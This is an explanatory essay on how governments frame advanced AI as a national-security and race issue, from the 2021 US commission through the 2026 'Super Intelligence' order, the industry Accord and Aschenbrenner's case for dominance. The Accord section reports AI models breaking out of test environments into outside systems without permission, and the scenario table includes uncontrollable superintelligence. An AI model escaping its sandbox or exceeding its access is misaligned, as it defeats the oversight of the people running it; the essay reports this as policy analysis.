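# Advanced AI as a national-security issue, and the claim that AGI is inevitable

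## Terms and ideas needed to follow the debate

Governments, AI companies and policy analysts increasingly discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Much of that discussion rests on two claims: that AI will decide the balance of power between states, and that it will arrive whatever anyone does. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slowing development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. President Donald Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Trump made the claim about power directly, and he also assumed that someone would win and therefore that the technology would arrive.

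### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, an AGI could both draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment. Definitions differ on how many tasks the system must master and which humans it must match, and whether AGI is near can depend on the definition used.

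*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) loosely defines AGI as systems that work across varied domains at or beyond human proficiency, and gives consumer services that run on large general-purpose models as examples of one kind of AGI. By that standard, AGI is already available to consumers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must equal the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every domain, from mathematics to literature, and act on its own over long periods in pursuit of complex goals. A model that outdid every living mathematician but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not qualify. Two people can therefore agree on what current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is years away.

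Published estimates of when AGI will arrive also vary widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, as well as writers who hold that AGI already exists. The survey is old for this field, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimated arrival dates have quickly moved earlier in recent years.

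The definition of AGI affects predictions about its consequences as well as its arrival date. People who argue that AGI would overturn the balance of power usually mean AGI in the strict sense, a system that could do most or all human work. An argument is inconsistent if it uses a looser definition to predict when AGI will arrive and the strict one to predict its consequences.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. More recently, the word has also become a political name for AI in general. Trump insists on calling AI of any kind "super intelligence", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, and the US government has used that name, or "SI", since September 2026. David Sacks,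 co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, still used the older meaning that month when he told company heads that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He meant a future system, not the products they were already selling.

The usual explanation of how AGI could quickly become superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. A very fast version is called an "intelligence explosion". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that recursive self-improvement has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The clearest example is AI agents that write much of the code for new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues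 add that AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware, by helping to design better chips and produce more of them.

A hypothetical schedule shows why the speed of the loop matters to states. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, so the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. The total time would never exceed two years, however many generations followed. A rival on the same schedule but three months behind will have finished only two generations when the leader finishes its fifth. Now suppose instead that each round of research is harder than the last, and better AI only offsets the added difficulty. Every generation then takes twelve months, and a three-month lead never puts the leader more than one generation ahead. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas must still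 go through procurement, production and everyday practice, which AI research does not speed up by itself.

### Decisive advantage, races and the security dilemma

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The holder could be a state, a company or some other group. A country with better aircraft or a richer economy than its rivals falls well short of this, because they can still resist it, and a rival with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy it. For a lead in AI to be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, it would have to remove that threat too, for example by enabling its holder to locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher and destroy them all in a first strike.

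Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument that AGI would lead to such a position. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and technological progress and improve a society's decisions. Massive economic and technological superiority would in turn give that society military superiority. Each step could fail separately, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI would end up in control of everyone else.

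A race to AGI is a contest in which states or companies try to reach AGI first because they believe that being first matters greatly. Two companies that hurry out new products to win customers are competing, but they are racing to AGI only if they aim to build it and care about doing so first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tie the idea closely to decisive advantage, because they hold that a race needs a finishing line. Countries do not race to a level of national income, because a country that is behind can keep growing and catch up. If no lead in AI were ever decisive, the loser of an AGI race could catch up too, and losing would be far less frightening. Any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would serve as the finishing line, even if it were not AGI.

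A government that accepts the case for racing wants to avoid slowing its own laboratories and to slow those of its rivals. It can try to slow rivals with export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or models to named countries. Pacing conflicts with racing because it means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Under the plan in Amodei's essay, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or armed force until it is in productive use. It matters to the race because a country could invent a powerful system first and still gain less from it than a rival that put a slightly weaker one into wide use.

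A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and so provoke them. Even states that want only safety can then end up in a race. Suppose the United States builds a large computing centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in American networks before an attacker does. The same centre could look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials in Beijing cannot tell which purpose it serves, so they build one too, and officials in Washington take the Chinese centre as proof that they were right to start. The dilemma is sharpest where attack has the advantage over defence and where nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. AI makes such judgements hard because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of its capabilities are often far off.

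Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, which they go on to reject, as a prisoner's dilemma with two players:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Only the order of the numbers matters, and much of the disagreement about racing is about that order. If being the only one to race were so dangerous that it was worth less than 3, a player who expected the rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

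To claim that AGI is inevitable is to claim that somebody will build it whatever a given actor, or everyone, chooses to do. The claim adds to the pressure because, if it is true, restraint can only change who builds AGI. Opponents of a slowdown are not the only people who make such claims. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", eight months before he called for pacing. He returned to the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". These are two different objections, since the first concerns what people could do and the second what they should do. Trump's remark in late September, "We can't stifle it", which Rugaber and colleagues quote, could express either. It also matters whose choices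 the speaker has in mind. If one company stopped, its competitors would probably continue, but it does not follow that they could not all stop together. In his challenge to the company heads, Sacks assumes that they could.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

National-security framing means describing AI chiefly as a matter of a state's survival or power, so that security takes priority over other concerns. For example, during the September exchange, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but did not want the country to lose its edge over China, because that "would be a national security threat", Superville and Tang reported. This framing allows safety rules only if they do not cause the country to lose that edge.

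In international relations, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. The Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, developed the theory in the 1990s. The process starts when a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of an object people value, such as the nation, a system of government or a way of life. This declaration is only an attempt, or "securitising move". It succeeds if an audience accepts it, and that audience may be the public, a legislature, the civil service or an industry. People who accept the claim then tolerate measures they would refuse in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or trade bans. Later scholars, many of them linked to the Paris School, put less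 weight on dramatic declarations and more on routine practices, such as the surveillance and paperwork through which officials come to handle a subject as a security matter.

Securitisation theory describes how people come to accept that something is a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Terrorism ranks far above road accidents in security policy, although road accidents kill many more people. But the British politicians who warned in the 1930s that Nazi Germany endangered their country were also making a securitising move, and they were right. Showing that somebody has securitised AI therefore doesn't prove that the danger is invented. Many theorists are still suspicious of the process, because issues treated as matters of survival tend to escape normal debate and scrutiny.

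Max applies the theory to AI by distinguishing "low-AGI", commercial products for the public, from "high-AGI", systems that states develop for defence, intelligence and their own survival. He expects security framing to succeed easily for the state systems and to meet resistance for the commercial ones, because people think about distant things abstractly and familiar things concretely. Researchers and customers use commercial AI every day and know where it fails, so they can weigh a claim that it threatens civilisation against their own experience. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival state's classified systems, so outsiders have to guess what those systems can do and what their owners intend, and they have little evidence with which to challenge an alarming account.

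Commercial AI can still come to be treated as a security issue, and Max names three conditions that make this more likely. The technology may advance until it could plausibly give a decisive military advantage. Security agencies may move development into secrecy, which creates the distance that abstract fears depend on. And an existing rivalry may have made the audience receptive, as competition with China has in the United States. European companies that have done good business in China are harder to persuade. Max's main example of a successful shift is the export controls that the US government introduced in October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Officials had earlier handled these sales as commercial licensing, but now restricted them on national-security grounds, citing the military uses of AI.

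Max's argument is conceptual and untested, and he leaves to future work whether psychological distance really affects decisions about AI in this way. The events of September 2026 only partly fit his account. Familiarity with commercial AI did not reassure some of the people who knew it best. Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had resigned over his concerns, gave some of the loudest warnings. Other industry leaders with similar knowledge, such as Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played the danger down. Max's condition about advancing technology may explain the alarm better than his contrast between near and distant things. The alarm also differed from the kind he mainly discusses, because Amodei and Coxon feared losing control of the systems at least as much as they feared a foreign state using them.

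### The factual questions that divide the positions

Some of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns values, such as how much risk a country should accept for the sake of power. Much of it turns on four questions of fact:

- How near is AGI? If it is decades away, there is little reason to hurry and more time to negotiate.
- Would a lead in AGI be decisive? If rivals could catch up or protect themselves, coming second would be a setback and not a defeat.
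- Is China racing to AGI? If it is not, an American race may provoke the contest that it is supposed to win.
- Could governments and companies slow development if they chose to? An inevitability claim in its strongest form requires the answer to be no, even if all of them acted together.

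## How governments came to describe advanced AI as strategically decisive

US officials described AI as decisive for national power several years before any of them based an argument on AGI. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice-chairman. The commissioners warned in their final report of March 2021 that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They named China as the main rival and thought it could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years.

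Schmidt and Work wrote that the competition was "not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. They saw the competition as having no end point. The commissioners proposed that the government raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, make the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, and keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

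### From broad competition to a programme for AGI

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the goal of a fixed lead in technologies such as advanced chips. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a target of two generations, this goal has no point at which a country can stop.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued the export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Officials wrote of "advanced computing", named China as the rival, and said it used such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. They did not cite AGI as a reason for the controls. The rule restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. That speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands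 of chips working together. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that exchanged data more slowly, and officials extended the rule to cover it in October 2023.

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum instructing defence and intelligence agencies on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models near the limit of current performance. He presented both faster adoption and safety testing as matters of national security. He warned that the country could lose ground to "strategic competitors" if its agencies took up AI too slowly, and told them to adopt it faster and to protect the American AI industry from foreign spies. He also told the government's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A companion document forbade agencies to take humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

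Less than four weeks later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners wrote that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a definition close to that of superintelligence. They proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for AI purchases, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Schmidt and Work had described a contest with no single goal, whereas the commission described the United States and China as competing to acquire AGI.

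Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise the comparison with the atomic bomb. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that people who cite an arms race with China are discarding the safety standards that the nuclear age produced. They point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and thought President Harry Truman was right to use the bomb. Starr later developed formal risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also held that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. Starr's limit applied to power stations, not weapons, so it is weak evidence of how carefully a wartime programme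 would proceed. But it does show that a government can impose strict limits on a dangerous technology during an arms race.

### Racing without AGI

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order to reverse Biden's AI policies and "enhance America's global AI dominance", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Dominance, a stronger word than leadership, became the usual term for the aim of policy. *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025 with nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supply, and lead in international diplomacy and security. The plan's three signatories wrote that the United States must win this race as it had won the space race, a comparison Schmidt and Work had rejected.

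America's AI Action Plan gave a different reason for wanting to win than the Review Commission had. It said that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. An AI ecosystem consists of chips, models, applications and the customers who use them. A country could have the largest one without building AGI, or could build AGI first and still fail to sell its systems to anyone.

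Officials can describe AI as a race without believing that AGI is imminent. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI and one of the three signatories, wrote in August 2025 that forecasts of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. The forecasts had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but he said the leading models were bunching together at similar levels of performance. If he was right, no laboratory was about to gain a decisive advantage. Sacks still pressed the race with China because he judged it largely by market share. In his view, the United States would win if most of the world ran on American chips and models.

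A race for customers can also require different measures. Trump signed three orders along with the Action Plan, which HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes as designed to strengthen the country's position in "the global AI race". In one of them, which appears in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he called AI "foundational" and set up a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. In December 2025 he went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved customers in China. Biden's officials had restricted such sales to preserve the American lead. Supporters of the new policy said sales would preserve it by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Because both sides appealed to national security, that appeal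 alone could not settle which of them was right.

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific work with AI. He declared in the order that the country was "in a race for global technology dominance", and compared the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces the order. The programme's purpose was scientific discovery, whereas the Review Commission had wanted a programme to acquire AGI.

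The next month Trump used the same reasoning against state AI laws. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that American leadership in AI would promote national security and "dominance across many domains". His main measure was to have the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, on the grounds that conflicting rules would slow American companies.

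That same month, on 18 December 2025, Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study technologies that could make AGI possible, examine what adversaries are doing, and draw up policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than any that now exist. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and it expires at the end of that year. Congress took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to have senior defence officials plan for it, but did not order the Pentagon to build it or fund a crash programme.

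### Security as a reason to restrict AI

By the middle of 2026 the US government was using security arguments to justify checking AI models as well as promoting them. On 2 June Trump signed an order mainly about the danger of cyberattacks. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In the Federal Register version (2026), he also promised a cybersecurity effort to improve both "our national security and our global AI dominance", and gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the defences of national-security computer systems. The order's rivals are unnamed adversaries who might steal American technology or attack American networks.

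The government also asked to see advanced models before the public did. Officials had considered asking for 90 days of early access but settled for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order let companies decide whether the government should review their models, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

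Garekar reports that later in June the US government banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Because the United States had no safety law written for AI, the government had to restrict an American company's product with export controls meant for foreign rivals.

The voluntary review fits Khlaaf and Myers West's account, in which race language weakens safety standards. The ban does not fit it well, because the government wanted dominance but still accepted a delay to two of the country's most advanced models once officials saw the models themselves as a security problem.

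### September 2026: "super intelligence" and the Accord

Trump made his remark about winning AI on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, after the heads of the leading AI companies had proposed a slowdown. Superville and Tang reported that he conceded "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Whether it would depends on the risk, since an American lead could make a Chinese attack less likely but would not make an American system easier to control.

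In the following days Trump called the warnings "a hoax", according to Garekar, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the companies Trump was overruling, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, together build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China.

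Sacks's answer to the companies is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI race. Garekar quotes him as writing that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, "I support your decision to be responsible". He suspected them of wanting rules that would handicap newer competitors. But if the country's survival depended on its lead, the government would have reason to object when the leading companies slowed down, whatever their motives. Sacks evidently thought that some voluntary delay would not endanger the country, or did not believe that the companies intended to slow down.

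Trump began to promote a new name for the technology later in the month. He told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made it sound fake, then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed the order, titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

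*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes passages in which Trump directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to reflect "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people" and described current systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The new name applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one.

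The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" without changing what the term covers. Trump defined Super Intelligence as everything "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal law. That law covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would include a program that suggests films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

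The new name blurs the difference between today's AI and superintelligence in the older sense. An official who says the United States leads the world in super intelligence may mean only that American companies have the best current products. Giella quotes a promise by Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The federal Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects on one of its lists had "AI" in their names.

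The order's language is almost entirely about promise, celebrating American inventors and presenting no foreign threat. Trump put more emphasis on security five days later, when he appointed his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its purpose, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to coordinate the federal effort and ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump also told the group to consult consumers and religious organisations. His choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he sees AI first as a security matter, though the group's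 work extends well beyond security.

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They called the document a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

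1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other computer systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
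4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Recent incidents prompted the provision about breaking into other systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

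The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so people with opposed views could sign or praise the same text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

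### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Amodei signed the Accord four days after a court ruled that the government could treat his company as a security risk. The dispute began over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of certain government contracts. One of the laws involved defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. Governments normally direct such measures at suppliers with ties to foreign rivals.

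Amodei argued in February that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also said the government had contradicted itself by threatening both to label Anthropic a danger to national security and to compel it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national defence. The government replied that a company able to change or restrict its model could interfere with military operations that depend on the model, and that the armed forces cannot let a supplier decide which missions are acceptable.

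The Pentagon had issued its designations under two laws, so two courts heard the case. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

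The rulings are compatible because the California court objected to the government's motive, while the appeals court accepted its assessment of a risk. The appeals ruling has wider implications for AI companies because every company that runs a model for its customers can update it, restrict it or train it to refuse some requests. If that ability is enough to make a supplier dangerous, the government could bring similar charges against any AI company that tried to hold it to conditions of use. The designation also shows how the security framing can change what counts as a safety measure. The Pentagon regarded the two limits that Anthropic considered safeguards as a possible point of failure in wartime.

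### Security arguments in Congress

Members of Congress have used security arguments on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the danger of losing ground to China as a reason for caution about new rules. In early December, Giella reports, Senator Bernie Sanders described AI as a "national emergency" and urged lawmakers to outlaw superintelligence and put the development of advanced AI on hold. In the terms of securitisation theory, both men claimed that the country faced a grave threat, which Johnson attributed to China and Sanders to the technology itself.

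The main bills lean towards Sanders's view of where the danger lies, but not towards his ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for frontier AI as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and each would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

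### Britain and Canada

Britain adopted the language of security without making a race its main theme. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The opponents he had in mind were mainly criminals and other malicious users. The institute's remit narrowed, but it continued to test advanced models and did not become a programme for building AI faster.

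A workshop involving the Canadian government gave national security a much broader meaning. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) summarise the discussion in *AI National Security Scenarios* and stress that their conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organisation. The paper is therefore evidence of what Canadian officials were willing to consider, not a statement of Canadian policy.

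The organisers varied three things: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They combined these into five possible situations for 2030, in which ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About as capable as today, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
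| Precarious precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | A threat to human existence | Cooperate to prevent its development |

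Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for all of these possibilities, including AGI or ASI within five years, but they don't predict that any of them will happen. They worry that a country could fall behind economically and militarily by adopting AI too slowly, a familiar concern in Washington. But they also recommend arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and a worldwide halt on AGI and ASI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

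The "hyperpower" scenario is the closest of the five to Trump's picture of a race with one winner. The system works as its owner intends and nobody loses control of it, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota still class the outcome as a security risk because a single unconstrained government, company or leader would have power over everyone else. They recommend checks against this concentration of power within companies, within states and between them.

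## The case that the first country to reach AGI gains lasting dominance

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a world with one all-powerful government as a danger to prevent. Others conclude that if one country is going to hold such power, it had better be their own or an ally. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AGI will greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself.
2. A small lead in AI will therefore grow into a large one.
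3. The leading country can turn that lead into economic and military power that no rival can match.
4. Rival states will try to build AGI too.
5. A state that wants to remain secure must therefore be first.

Some opponents of racing accept that AGI could speed up AI research. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains how in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. A laboratory needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train an advanced model, but can then run many copies of it at once. If the model were as good as the laboratory's best few researchers, the copies could do the work of hundreds of thousands of people. Some experts think the step from AGI to superintelligence would then take between a few months and a few years. Bengio still opposes hurrying to get there first, because he thinks this is "a race where everyone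 could lose".

Faster research would widen the gap between a leader and a follower, as in the earlier schedule, where a three-month lead grew to three generations. A follower that worked just as hard could still fall further behind, because the leader would always have better automated researchers.

According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), the leader would gain military power by spending its extra national income on its armed forces and by using its better AI to improve weapons. Even the economic route could work quickly if growth were fast enough. If two countries' economies started at the same size and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after ten years.

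A government can act on this argument without being certain of it. Suppose it gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. Then all four have about a 24% chance of being true, and most governments would do a great deal to avoid that much risk of permanent subjection to a rival. But a government that reasons this way must also weigh the uncertain dangers of racing, such as losing control of its own AI, which could be just as permanent.

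### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

The best-known statement of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security, and he later founded an AI investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in other people believing that AI will progress rapidly, although he published the essays before he started it.

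Aschenbrenner begins with the claim that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" (quoted in Bednar, 2024, *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*). He bases it on the growth of computing power and on improvements in algorithms, the methods a laboratory uses to turn computing power into a capable model. In his account, AGI would then do the research that leads to superintelligence, which would be the main source of the military advantage.

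Aschenbrenner makes the military case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. If it set them to work on weapons, it might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to an army that starts with horses and rifles, gets tanks a couple of years later, nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth aircraft soon afterwards.

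Aschenbrenner's evidence that such a lead wins wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. If superintelligence packed a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead would be worth about ten years at the ordinary pace. A country two or three years ahead would then have the same technological advantage that the coalition had.

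The war is imperfect evidence of what technology can do by itself. The ground attack followed more than five weeks of bombing. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. Swarms of tiny drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining enemy missile. He offers these as untested possibilities. He adds that if AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's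 forces by hacking them.

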